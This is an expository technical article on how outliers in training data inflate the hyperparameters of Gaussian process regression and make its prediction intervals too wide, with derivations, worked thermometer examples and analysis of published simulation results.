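# Outliers in training data and over-wide prediction intervals in Gaussian process regression

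## Gaussian process regression, its prediction intervals and outliers

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements. For any new input, it gives a predicted value and an interval around it that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The method is also called kriging, a name that Gramacy, in *Gaussian Process Regression*, traces to geostatistics. Engineers call it a Gaussian process surrogate when they use it as a fast approximation of a slow computer simulation. De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, mention uses including the calibration of measurement systems, clinical assessment and the tuning of particle accelerators.

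Much of the appeal of Gaussian process regression lies in its prediction intervals, but when some of the training values are wrong, these intervals often become too wide everywhere, including far from the bad values. They then contain nearly every good test value but are too wide to predict any of them precisely.

### From a few thermometers to a function

Gaussian process regression uses measurements to calculate both a prediction and its margin of error. Suppose five thermometers stand one metre apart along a wall, and someone wants the temperature halfway between the second and the third. If those two read nearly the same, a value close to both is a good guess and the error is probably small. Ten metres past the last thermometer, the readings help little, so the best guess is the usual temperature of the place, with a wide margin.

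The latent function f gives the noise-free temperature at each position x, which nobody observes directly. A reading y is that temperature plus an error, y = f(x) + ε. The standard model treats the errors as independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ² at every position. Geostatisticians call this noise variance the nugget.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The model starts from such a distribution for f, and the kernel gives it its shape. The kernel k(x, x′) is the function that sets how strongly the latent values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential:

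k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² controls how far the latent function varies from its mean. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the kernel determines almost everything about how a GP generalises.

Now take n readings, each expressed as a departure from the mean, and stack them in a column y. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k₀ the column of kernel values between a new input x₀ and each training input, and I the identity matrix. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, derive the mean m and variance v of the latent value at x₀:

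m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x₀) = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k₀

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is its value before any data, s², minus an amount that depends on how close the training inputs are to the point being predicted.

Suppose a single thermometer reads 0.8 degrees above the local average, with s² = 1, ℓ = 1 metre and σ = 0.1 degrees. At the thermometer's position, the predictive mean is 0.8/1.01 = 0.79 and the predictive variance is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01. One metre away, the kernel value falls to 0.61, the mean falls to 0.48 and the variance rises to 0.64. Ten metres away, the mean is 0 and the variance is back at 1.

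The readings y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, a property of the Gaussian distribution that Rasmussen and Williams point out. If the thermometer had been broken and had read 8 instead of 0.8, the predicted value would have been ten times as large and the variance would have been the same. A corrupted value can therefore widen the interval only by changing the estimates of σ², s² and ℓ, which nearly everyone makes from the same data.

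### An interval for the function and an interval for a reading

The predictive variance v describes uncertainty about the latent function. A 95% interval for the latent value is therefore m ± 1.96√v. A new reading carries its own error on top, so the interval for a reading adds the noise variance:

m(x₀) ± 1.96 √(v(x₀) + σ²)

An interval's half-width is the distance from its centre to its edge. Strictly, a "prediction interval" is the interval for a reading, but many papers use "confidence interval" for both this and the interval for the underlying function.

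The two intervals behave very differently as data accumulates. At the position of the single thermometer above, the half-width is 0.195 for the latent value and 0.28 for a new reading. After a hundred independent readings at that position, the half-width for the latent value shrinks to 0.02, while the half-width for a new reading falls only to 0.197. It can never fall below 1.96σ, which is 0.196 here. When data is plentiful, the width of the prediction interval therefore depends almost entirely on σ². The standard model uses the same σ² at every input, so an error in σ² widens or narrows the interval everywhere.

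### Fitting the hyperparameters

The noise variance, the signal variance and the length scale, together with a smoothness setting in some kernels, are the model's hyperparameters. Analysts usually choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model gives to the training values after averaging over all the latent functions it allows. In logarithms, with X for the training inputs:

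log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The last term is a constant. The term containing y measures fit to the data, and it improves when the hyperparameters allow large departures from the mean. The term with the determinant |K + σ²I| penalizes flexibility, because a model that could have produced many different data sets spreads its probability over all of them and so assigns less to the one that occurred.

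Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, suggests a simpler analogue with no function, in which n numbers are drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance σ². Up to a constant, the log likelihood is a fit term, −½ Σy²/σ², minus a penalty, (n/2) log σ². Take 100 numbers whose squares average 0.01. Raising σ² from 0.01 to 0.02 improves the fit term by 25 but increases the penalty by 34.7. Lowering it to 0.005 reduces the penalty by 34.7 but worsens the fit term by 50. Both changes lower the log likelihood, which is highest when σ² equals the average square, 0.01.

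In a full GP the noise estimate also depends on the length scale, because a jump between neighbouring readings can be fitted either as noise or as real variation in f. Rasmussen and Williams show this on data drawn from a GP with length scale 1, signal standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3 and refitted the other parameters, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005 and the curve followed individual points. When they fixed it at 3, the estimate rose to 0.89 and the fit was a slowly varying curve with a lot of noise. That noise level makes the half-width of the prediction interval for a new reading at least 1.74, when 0.196 would have been enough, even though the data contained no bad readings. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true settings in this case, but *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* (Williams,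 2006) shows that it can have several local maxima, each a different interpretation of the same data.

The common alternative is leave-one-out fitting. The analyst removes one training point at a time, predicts it from all the others, and picks the hyperparameters that give the removed values the highest total log probability. The log marginal likelihood is also a sum of log predictive probabilities, but each value is predicted only from the values before it in some ordering. According to Williams, the marginal likelihood is the probability of the data given the model's assumptions, whereas the leave-one-out score estimates predictive performance whether or not those assumptions hold, and so should cope better with a wrong model. Scoring the removed points by squared error alone does not help with intervals, because it ignores the predicted variances and so leaves the overall scale of the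 kernel undetermined.

### Outliers by source

All these formulas assume Gaussian noise, in large part for convenience. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2024) observe in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* that Gaussian errors keep every calculation exact, so practitioners often use them even where the assumption is wholly inappropriate. They list faulty measurements, broken sensors, extreme weather, stock market sell-offs and genetic mutations among the sources of outliers, and typing errors would also fit.

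An outlier in training data can be a false reading, such as one from a broken sensor, or a correct record of a real event, such as a sell-off. In both cases, the process being modelled did not produce the value. A useful definition of an outlier is therefore a training value, of any size, that comes from some other process.

The usual model for outliers is a contamination model, in which most readings have the ordinary error and a fixed share, the contamination rate, have an error from a much wider distribution. In the running example in the following chapters, 90% of readings have Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1 and the other 10% have Gaussian error with standard deviation 1.

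Even here, where the corrupted errors are typically ten times as large as the clean ones, the size of an error does not reliably show whether a reading is corrupted. About 15% of the corrupted readings fall within 0.196 of the latent function and look like clean ones. About 5% of the clean readings fall outside that band by chance, and clean readings are so much more numerous that if an analyst deleted every reading outside the band, about a third of the deleted readings would be clean.

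A reading can conflict with the model without being an outlier. De Boi and Van Soom built a test function that oscillates quickly on one stretch and smoothly elsewhere, then fitted a GP with a length scale kept too long to follow the fast part. About 13 of the 40 readings conflicted with the model, and all of them were correct measurements. De Boi and Van Soom argue that it is better to revise the model than to delete readings like these.

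Contamination takes other forms too. Altamirano and colleagues illustrate the problem by replacing 10% of the data with uniformly distributed values, and De Boi and Van Soom shift a few neighbouring readings by the same amount, as a miscalibrated instrument might. *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* (Majal and Chughtai, 2026) lets the contamination differ from one observation to the next. Whether outliers widen the interval depends on the form of contamination. In a synthetic test in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026), the outliers came in a block, and the GP fitted them closely and became more overconfident as the data set grew. Over-wide intervals are expected when the bad readings are scattered among good ones, as in the running example.

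### Coverage

Coverage is the usual standard for judging whether a prediction interval is too wide. Nominal coverage is the share of new values that the interval is designed to contain, 95% in most work. Empirical coverage is the share it contains in a test. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) calls a method overconfident when its empirical coverage is below the nominal level and under-confident when it is above. The second case, also called over-coverage, is a sign that the intervals are wider than they need to be. Empirical coverage is an average over inputs, so a method with 95% coverage overall could have 99% in one region and 80% in another.

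A coverage test has to check each interval against the kind of value it was built to contain. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) checks coverage with the latent variance and the noise variance added together, since its intervals are for new observations. A mismatch can make correct intervals appear to over-cover. After the hundred thermometer readings above, the prediction interval of ±0.197 would contain the noise-free temperature essentially always, because it was built to hold noisy readings. The latent interval of ±0.02 would contain only about 15% of new readings.

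In the contaminated example, assume for simplicity that the model has learned the latent function exactly, so that only noise remains. An interval with half-width 0.196 then contains 95% of clean readings. Doubling the half-width to 0.392 raises coverage to 99.99%, which is severe over-coverage for a nominal 95% interval. An increase of this size is realistic. In one simulation by De Boi and Van Soom, shifting three of 40 readings raised the fitted noise variance to almost four times its true value, which nearly doubles the standard deviation.

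If the test set has the same 10% of corrupted readings as the training set, the narrow interval, which is correct for clean readings, contains only 87% of the test readings, and the doubled interval contains 93%. The doubled interval is therefore twice as wide as it should be for clean readings but slightly too narrow for the mixture. Below, the clean target means uncorrupted values, and the contaminated target means the next reading, whether corrupted or not.

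Statisticians disagree about whether the extra width that outliers add to a GP's prediction intervals correctly describes future readings or is an error in the fit. Some accept the width as an accurate summary of the data. Others change the model so that corrupted readings count for less, or keep the model and rescale its intervals to match its prediction errors.

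## How a corrupted training point widens the interval

With fixed hyperparameters, a corrupted reading moves the centre of a Gaussian process's interval but does not change its width, because the variance formula does not contain the readings. The interval widens only when the analyst re-estimates the hyperparameters from data that include the bad reading. The refit can raise the noise variance, raise the signal variance or shorten the length scale, depending on which hyperparameters are free to change.

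### Fixed hyperparameters

Suppose eleven thermometers hang at the same spot, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the signal variance is 1. If one thermometer reads a degree too high, the predicted temperature rises by 0.09 degrees, but the half-width of the 95% interval for the true temperature stays at 0.059 degrees. The interval then contains the true temperature about one time in seven instead of 95% of the time, so it is too narrow rather than too wide.

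Altamirano and colleagues measured how far the fitted distribution over functions moves when a corrupted value replaces one training value. For a standard GP, this distance grows without bound as the corrupted value gets further from the original.

Deleting the faulty thermometer would correct the mean but also raise the half-width slightly, from 0.059 to 0.062. De Boi and Van Soom prove in general that if the kernel and the noise variance stay the same, removing readings never reduces the predictive variance at any input. So when an analyst deletes suspicious points, refits the model and gets narrower intervals, the narrowing comes entirely from the new hyperparameters.

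### The noise variance

In the running example, the clean errors have variance 0.01 and the corrupted tenth have variance 1. Both kinds of error average zero, so the variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

When there is enough data to estimate the latent function accurately, the fitted noise variance matches the average squared error, as it did in Rasmussen's analogue. The variance is then about 0.109, and the corrupted tenth of the data contributes 92% of it. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.1 for the clean readings. Where data is plentiful enough that noise accounts for nearly all of the interval's width, the 95% prediction interval has a half-width of 0.65 instead of 0.196. This is 3.3 times too wide for clean readings, and the interval contains all but about one in ten billion of them.

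These figures are illustrative, and results from a real fit would vary around them. With 100 readings, the average squared error has a mean of 0.109 and a standard deviation of 0.054, so a typical fit estimates the noise standard deviation at between 0.23 and 0.40. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the true value.

A single error of size d among n readings adds roughly d²/n to the estimated noise variance σ². With 100 readings and a clean variance of 0.01, one error of size 1 adds 0.01, which doubles the variance and widens every noise-dominated interval by about 40%. An error of size 10, which a misplaced decimal point could easily produce, makes those intervals about ten times too wide. Because every input shares the same σ², a broken thermometer at one end of a wall widens the prediction interval at the other end.

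Intervals far from the data change much less because the signal variance already accounts for most of their width. With s² = 1, their half-width rises only from 1.97 to 2.06. The interval for the latent function widens near the data because a higher σ² gives each reading less weight. After a hundred readings at one position, its half-width is 0.02 with the correct noise variance and 0.065 with the inflated one, again 3.3 times as wide.

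In a full GP the curve is not known in advance, and part of each error can disappear into it. For a fixed kernel, De Boi and Van Soom show that whenever the marginal likelihood has its maximum at a positive noise variance, that variance satisfies

σ̂² = ‖e‖² / tr S, with e = Sy and S = σ̂²(K + σ̂²I)⁻¹

Here e holds the differences between the readings and the fitted curve at the training inputs, ‖e‖² is the sum of their squares, and tr S, the sum of the diagonal entries of S, is the effective number of readings left over after fitting the curve. The equation does not give the noise variance directly, because S also depends on σ̂². An outlier raises the estimate more when the fitted curve passes further from it.

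How closely the fitted curve follows an error depends on the error's shape. Any set of n readings is a sum of n patterns, from slow waves to rapid zigzags, and the kernel assigns a variance λ to each. The curve keeps the share λ/(λ + σ²) of a pattern and leaves σ²/(λ + σ²) in the residuals. A smooth kernel gives the zigzags almost no variance, so they stay almost entirely in the residuals. In one of De Boi and Van Soom's examples, with 40 evenly spaced inputs and a length scale of 0.3 on an interval of length 2, 29 of the 40 patterns had a lower variance than the noise. An isolated bad reading is a spike, which contains slow and fast patterns in roughly equal amounts, so most of it stays in the residuals. In a similar design, they found that 79% of an error at an interior point remained in that point's residual, but only 34% of an error at the edge, where the point has neighbours on only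 one side and the curve can bend towards the bad value.

The inflation can also reinforce itself. As σ² rises, more patterns fall below it, and the curve smooths out variation it would otherwise have followed, so real features of the function add to the residuals. In the running example, this happens to every pattern with variance between 0.01 and 0.109. The denominator tr S also rises, which offsets part of the effect. De Boi and Van Soom warn that a discrepancy in the data does not always raise the noise estimate. The outcome depends on the error's shape and how it lines up with the latent function.

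### Why a larger variance raises the likelihood

A residual of size r contributes −½r²/σ² − ½ log σ² to the log likelihood, apart from a constant. The first term penalizes a residual in proportion to its square, while the second penalizes the variance only in proportion to its logarithm. The table shows the effect for 100 readings from the running example, with the latent function known and an average squared error of exactly 0.109.

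| Noise variance σ² | Fit term | Variance term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −545 | +230 | −315 |
| 0.05 | −109 | +150 | +41 |
| 0.109 | −50 | +111 | +61 |
| 0.5 | −11 | +35 | +24 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Raising the noise variance from the clean value of 0.01 to 0.109 improves the fit term by 495 and worsens the variance term by 119. The net gain is about 375 units of log likelihood, too large for a mild prior on the noise variance to reverse. In the table, a variance about eleven times too small lowers the log likelihood by 375 units from its best value, while one about nine times too large lowers it by only 66. When the data contain both small and large errors, the fitted variance therefore ends up near the value that the large errors require.

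A corrupted reading widens the interval at every input because all the readings share one variance. At σ² = 0.01, a reading with an error of 1 adds 50 to the fit penalty. If that reading had its own variance, raising it to 1 would cut the fit penalty to 0.5 and add only 2.3 to the variance term, without affecting the other readings. With a shared variance, the same increase would add 2.3 for each of the 100 readings. The best shared variance is therefore too large for the clean readings and too small for the corrupted one.

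A model in which the noise varies with the input comes closer to giving the bad readings their own variance. Cowley (2022), in *Mixture-model likelihoods for outlier detection*, fitted such a model to data resembling measurements of an electric motor's power output at different currents. Five of the roughly 1,000 points were outliers, and they had a visible effect around one value of the current. The fitted mean stayed adequate, but the noise estimate rose sharply near the outliers, making the interval there too wide for the motor's normal behaviour. The rest of the range did not get the same extra width. The widening stays local when the bad readings lie together. If they are spread evenly over the inputs, as in the running example, a smoothly varying noise level would rise everywhere because there is no clean region where it can fall.

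### The signal variance

Analysts often fix the noise variance near zero, most commonly when the training values come from a deterministic computer simulation. These simulations still produce outliers, for example when a run stops before it converges. The noise term then cannot account for the bad value, so refitting raises the signal variance instead.

The estimate has a closed form. Write the kernel matrix as s²C, where C contains the correlations between training inputs and has ones on its diagonal. With no noise and a known mean of zero, the log marginal likelihood is

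−yᵀC⁻¹y / (2s²) − (n/2) log s² − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π

Setting its derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

ŝ² = yᵀC⁻¹y / n

ŝ² is the average squared reading after allowing for correlation. If the readings were uncorrelated, C would be the identity matrix and ŝ² would be the plain average of the squared readings.

Now add an error of size d to the training value at point m. If u is the column with a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere, the corrupted data are y + du, and the quadratic form becomes

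(y + du)ᵀC⁻¹(y + du) = yᵀC⁻¹y + 2d(C⁻¹y)ₘ + d²(C⁻¹)ₘₘ

The added terms have a simple meaning, which comes from a standard identity that Bachoc (2013) uses in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*. Leave out point m and predict it from all the others. With s² = 1, the variance of that prediction is cₘ² = 1/(C⁻¹)ₘₘ, and the leave-one-out residual is rₘ = (C⁻¹y)ₘ/(C⁻¹)ₘₘ. Substituting both, the amount added to the quadratic form is

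((rₘ + d)² − rₘ²) / cₘ²

The error d changes the leave-one-out residual of its own point by d. The estimate rises by the increase in the square of that residual, divided by n times the leave-one-out variance. When d is large compared with rₘ, the rise is close to d²/(n cₘ²).

The effect of an error therefore depends on the leave-one-out variance as well as on the error's size. This variance is small when the function is smooth and the inputs are close together, because a point can then be predicted almost perfectly from its neighbours. In that case, an error that would be unremarkable in sparse, rough data is extremely improbable, and only a very large signal variance makes it plausible.

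The next table shows how quickly this happens. It compares a rough kernel, the exponential exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), with the smooth squared exponential when a point is predicted from one neighbour on each side. The last column assumes a function with true signal variance 1 whose values are exact except for the corrupted errors of the running example, which affect 10% of values and have standard deviation 1. The expected estimate is then 1 + 0.1/c².

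| Kernel | Spacing, in length scales | Leave-one-out variance c² | Increase in the quadratic form for d = 1 | Factor by which intervals widen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| Exponential | 0.25 | 0.24 | 4.1 | 1.19 |
| Squared exponential | 1 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 1.13 |
| Squared exponential | 0.5 | 0.030 | 33 | 2.1 |
| Squared exponential | 0.25 | 0.0019 | 513 | 7.2 |

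For the exponential kernel, these figures hold for any interior point of a long, evenly spaced design, because more distant points add no information once the two neighbours are known. For the squared exponential, more distant points lower c² further, so an outlier does more damage than the last three rows show. Denser sampling normally narrows the interval, but here it makes an outlier more harmful.

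The experiment in Mukangango, Muyskens and Priest (2024), *A Robust Approach to Gaussian Processes Implementation*, fits this pattern. They simulated surfaces of three degrees of smoothness and doubled 10% of the training values. They fixed the noise variance at 10⁻¹⁴ and computed the signal variance from the closed form above, averaged over small neighbourhoods of points. The median interval became 28% wider on the roughest surface and about 60 times wider on the smoothest. They also re-estimated the smoothness, so the signal variance may not account for all of the widening.

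The widened interval has a different shape from one widened by noise. Without noise, the predictive variance at x₀ is ŝ²(1 − c₀ᵀC⁻¹c₀), where c₀ holds the correlations between x₀ and the training inputs. Raising ŝ² multiplies this variance by the same factor at every input and leaves the predicted mean unchanged. At a training input the variance is zero whatever ŝ² is. The interval therefore widens between the training points but has zero width at each of them, including the corrupted point, where it is centred on the wrong value.

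### The length scale and smoothness

An isolated spike is much more probable under a rough kernel than a smooth one, so refitting can also make the curve rougher. For example, suppose three evenly spaced, noise-free readings are 0, d and 0, and the signal variance of a squared exponential kernel is re-estimated for each length scale. Shortening the length scale from four times the spacing to the spacing itself multiplies the likelihood by about 86 for any nonzero d, because the estimated signal variance ŝ² scales with d². In a real data set, the clean readings counteract this effect because they favor a long length scale. Whether the fitted length scale shortens depends on how many spikes there are and how strongly the rest of the data indicate a smooth function.

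A shorter length scale widens the interval between training points. For a point halfway between two noise-free readings one metre apart, with s² = 1, the half-width is 0.34 at a length scale of one metre and 1.16 at half a metre, which is 3.4 times as wide. In the simulated example from *Regression* with too short a length scale, the error bars also grew rapidly away from the data points. Because one length scale applies to the whole input range, a few spikes in one region that shorten it also widen the intervals between training points in all the others.

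Close to the data, corrupted values can instead make the interval too narrow. A curve that passes through the bad values needs little noise, so the noise estimate falls and the interval near each training point can shrink around a wrong value. A wrong kernel does not by itself guarantee wide intervals. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, studied Gaussian data fitted with a kernel of the wrong smoothness. The usual variance formula gave values that were too low, and the intervals contained the truth less often than they should. Those data had no outliers, so the wide intervals in the running example come from the corrupted values and not from model error in general.

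Limits on the hyperparameters affect which of them accounts for the misfit. When De Boi and Van Soom fitted their partly oscillating function, they kept the length scale at or above 0.2, and the fitted noise variance rose to about ninety times its true value. Without that limit, most fits had a length scale near 0.05, followed the oscillation and predicted poorly on the smooth stretch. Analysts often set a lower limit on the length scale to stop a GP from overfitting. When the data contain outliers, that limit likewise raises the fitted noise variance, which widens every prediction interval.

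### Leave-one-out fitting

Leave-one-out fitting can still widen the interval because the held-out values include the corrupted ones, although Williams expects it to cope better with a wrong model. Each held-out value contributes −(yᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²) − ½ log σᵢ² to the score, where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance predicted from the other points. The score again penalizes large residuals quadratically and large variances logarithmically. In the running example with the latent function known, the leave-one-out score and the log likelihood are the same sum, so maximizing either gives a noise variance of 0.109.

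When the function has to be learned, an outlier also distorts the predictions at neighbouring points. An error d at point m adds d to the residual at m and dQᵢₘ/Qᵢᵢ to the residual at every other point i, where Q = C⁻¹, because the bad value helps to predict those points. With the exponential kernel and a spacing of half a length scale, the error shifts the prediction at each of the two neighbours by 0.44d, so one bad reading produces three bad residuals.

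The effect on the signal variance follows from the leave-one-out estimate that Bachoc analyses. It is the value of s² at which the squared leave-one-out residuals, each divided by its predicted variance, average exactly 1:

ŝ²_LOO = (1/n) Σ rᵢ²/cᵢ²

Suppose the error at point m is equally likely to be positive or negative. On average, it raises the maximum-likelihood estimate by d²Qₘₘ/n. It raises the leave-one-out estimate by the same amount plus d²/n times the sum of Qᵢₘ²/Qᵢᵢ over all other points. None of the extra terms is negative, so for a fixed correlation matrix the average rise in the leave-one-out estimate is at least as large as the average rise in the likelihood estimate. In the exponential example, it is 39% larger.

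This may seem to conflict with Bachoc's main result, which favours leave-one-out fitting when the model is wrong. Bachoc generated data from one correlation function, fitted the signal variance using another, and measured how close the predicted variance came to the actual expected squared error. When the two functions matched, maximum likelihood did better. Both estimates were correct on average, but the likelihood estimate had a variance of 2/n, the lowest possible, while the leave-one-out estimate had a variance of at least 2/n, which could come close to 2 however many points there were. When the functions differed, leave-one-out fitting did better. Rivera likewise describes cross-validation, which includes leave-one-out fitting, as more robust to a wrong covariance function but with more variable estimates.

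There is no conflict, because Bachoc's data contained no corrupted values. When the correlation function is wrong, large leave-one-out residuals are evidence that the model predicts badly, and widening the interval is the right response. When the data contain outliers, a large residual can also mean that the model predicted well and the reading was wrong. Leave-one-out fitting cannot separate the two cases because it adjusts the variance to the errors in predicting recorded values, one in ten of which is corrupted in the running example.

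The simulation by Mukangango and colleagues tests this directly, because the intervals that widened so much came from a leave-one-out fit. Their method, MuyGPs, saves computing time by predicting each held-out point from only its nearest neighbours. It minimises the squared residual divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. Using only a few neighbours does not protect the prediction either, because with 10% of values corrupted and, say, 30 neighbours, the average neighbourhood contains three bad values.

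### Clusters of outliers

Bad readings that lie together and share the same error can leave the interval's width almost unchanged. Suppose five readings at one position, several length scales from any others, are all too high by 1, with s² = 1 and σ = 0.1. Because the kernel allows the latent function to be 1 above its mean, the shared error lowers the log likelihood by only about 0.5. Five errors of the same size scattered singly among dense clean readings would lower it by about 250. When the errors form a cluster, raising the noise variance barely improves the likelihood, so the fit follows the bad readings and keeps the interval narrow. In *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, a GP closely fitted a block of outliers in this way.

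Leave-one-out fitting does no better, because the readings in the cluster predict one another. When the analyst holds out one of the five readings, the other four predict a value within 0.0025 of the error they share, and the residual looks normal. Statisticians call this masking. De Boi and Van Soom show that holding out the whole group at once restores the large residual, because the prediction then uses only readings from outside the group.

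The curve can follow a cluster of bad readings only if the cluster is wide enough for the length scale or far enough from good readings. In De Boi and Van Soom's simulation with three shifted readings among 40, the three were adjacent and spanned about 0.1 on average, while the length scale could not fall below 0.2. Clean readings on both sides kept the curve from following the shifted ones, so the noise variance rose even though the bad readings agreed with each other.

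## Measured effects of corrupted training data on width and coverage

Experiments on GP models without protection against outliers confirm that scattered bad readings widen the prediction intervals most where the function is smooth. In the best-documented case, the widening is close to what the formulas give.

### Surfaces with a tenth of the values doubled

The most detailed measurements come from Mukangango, Muyskens and Priest (2024), in *A robust approach to Gaussian process implementation*, the journal version of the study whose simulated surfaces appeared in the last section. They drew each surface on a 100 by 100 grid from a GP with a Matérn kernel, which has a setting that controls how jagged or smooth the functions are. At a setting of 0.5, it is the exponential kernel. They trained on 90% of the points, tested on the other 10%, and doubled a random tenth of the training values.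 They left the test values clean, so the coverage figures refer to the clean target. They ran the procedure 100 times at each of three smoothness settings.

The study's standard model is MuyGPs with its leave-one-out loss, and the true length scale is treated as known. The widths below are measured from one edge of the 95% interval to the other, and the error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted values.

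| Smoothness | Width, clean | Width, corrupted | Coverage, clean | Coverage, corrupted | RMSE, clean | RMSE, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.59 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.344 | 1.93 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.089 | 0.206 |
| 1.0 | 0.034 | 2.07 | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.21 |

The model is well calibrated on clean data. A 95% interval for a Gaussian error should have a full width of 3.92 times the RMSE, and all three clean rows come close to that. Corruption multiplies the widths by 1.3, 5.6 and 61. On the smoothest surface, about 0.1% of test values fall outside their intervals after corruption, compared with the expected 5%.

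Part of the widening is justified, because the predictions get worse too. The fitted surface passes through the doubled values, so predictions near them include part of the error. A rough calculation for smoothness 0.5 gives an RMSE of 0.20, close to the 0.206 that Mukangango and colleagues measured. It assumes that the prediction is the plain average of the four nearest training values, that each of these has one chance in ten of being doubled, and that the surface has variance 1. The doubled values then add 0.0325 to the mean squared error, on top of about 0.008 for the clean surface.

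On the smoothest surface, the measured interval width was 2.07, whereas an interval matched to an RMSE of 0.21 would be about 0.82 wide. A factor of about 23 in the 61-fold widening corresponds to larger errors, and the remaining factor of 2.6 is excess width.

The excess is even larger for a typical test point, because about two thirds of the test points have no doubled value among their four nearest neighbours. On the smoothest corrupted surface, the median absolute error is 0.056 and the interval half-width is about 1.03, which is 18 times as large. In a calibrated Gaussian model the half-width is 2.9 times the median error, and the ratio is between 2.7 and 3.1 in all the clean rows of the study.

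### Why the smoother surfaces suffer more

After the corruption, the intervals on the two smoother surfaces have almost the same width, 1.93 and 2.07, although their clean widths differ tenfold. The closed form for the signal variance predicts this. Doubling a value adds an error equal to the value itself, so on a surface with variance 1 the squared errors average 1, as in the running example. The estimate ŝ² is therefore again about 1 + 0.1/c², where c² is the leave-one-out variance. A test point on this grid is about as hard to predict as a left-out training point, so its predictive variance is close to ŝ²c², which equals

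c² + 0.1

The leave-one-out variance cancels out of the second term, so the outliers add a fixed amount to the variance whatever the surface is like. On a smooth surface, that amount makes up nearly all of the variance. The interval widens by a very large proportion there only because the clean interval was so narrow.

The study's variances from clean data can be used in place of c². They agree well with theory. For an exponential kernel on a grid with a spacing of 0.01 length scales, the theoretical variance when predicting a point from its four neighbours is 0.0079, and the measured value is 0.0077.

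| Smoothness | Leave-one-out variance c² | Predicted width, corrupted | Measured width, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 2.63 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.0077 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.00008 | 1.24 | 2.07 |

The calculation reproduces the pattern, but on the smoother surfaces the measured intervals are 1.5 and 1.7 times as wide as predicted. The calculation fixes the smoothness at its true value, whereas MuyGPs re-estimates it from the corrupted data. It also ignores the residuals that a doubled value creates at its neighbours. Either difference could explain part of the gap, but the published results do not separate their effects.

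Unlike the errors in the running example, the doubled values in this study always move away from zero, so nearby ones err in the same direction. Where the surface is close to zero, doubling changes the values very little. Errors equally likely to be positive or negative would shift the predictions less but add the same 0.1 to the variance.

### Two unprotected models that are harder to interpret

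Mukangango and colleagues also fitted two other ordinary models to the same surfaces by maximum likelihood: a conventional GP, which uses all the data at once, and a local approximate GP, which builds a small separate model around each prediction point.

| Model | Smoothness | Width, clean | Width, corrupted | Coverage, clean | Coverage, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional GP | 0.1 | 2.70 | 3.66 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
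| Conventional GP | 0.5 | 3.68 | 4.97 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Conventional GP | 1.0 | 2.84 | 3.86 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Local GP | 0.1 | 3.29 | 6.44 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
| Local GP | 0.5 | 1.81 | 7.80 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Local GP | 1.0 | 0.70 | 7.03 | 0.905 | 0.986 |

Every width and coverage increases, which agrees with the MuyGPs results. The sizes of the increases are much less trustworthy, starting with the conventional GP on clean data. At smoothness 0.1, its reported RMSE is 0.017, its interval width is 2.70 and its coverage is 0.957, which cannot all be correct for the same predictions. The interval's half-width is 1.35, so any test value outside it has an error of at least 1.35. If 4.3% of test values had errors that large, the RMSE would be at least 0.28.

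An RMSE of 0.017 is also implausible. A surface this jagged varies so much between neighbouring grid points that MuyGPs, which is almost perfectly calibrated, has an RMSE of 0.59, and no method could do dramatically better from the same data. One possible explanation is that the conventional GP's error was computed on the training points, which a nearly noise-free GP reproduces almost exactly, while its width and coverage were computed on the test points.

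The widths also cast doubt on the conventional GP's fit. An interval based only on the mean and variance of the surface, ignoring the data, would be 3.92 wide. The conventional GP's intervals from clean data are nearly that wide, even on the smoothest surface, where those of MuyGPs are 0.034 wide. Corruption widens the conventional GP's intervals by 35% or 36% at every smoothness. If the fit had been working properly, the widening should have increased steeply with smoothness, as it did for MuyGPs. These rows therefore support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size.

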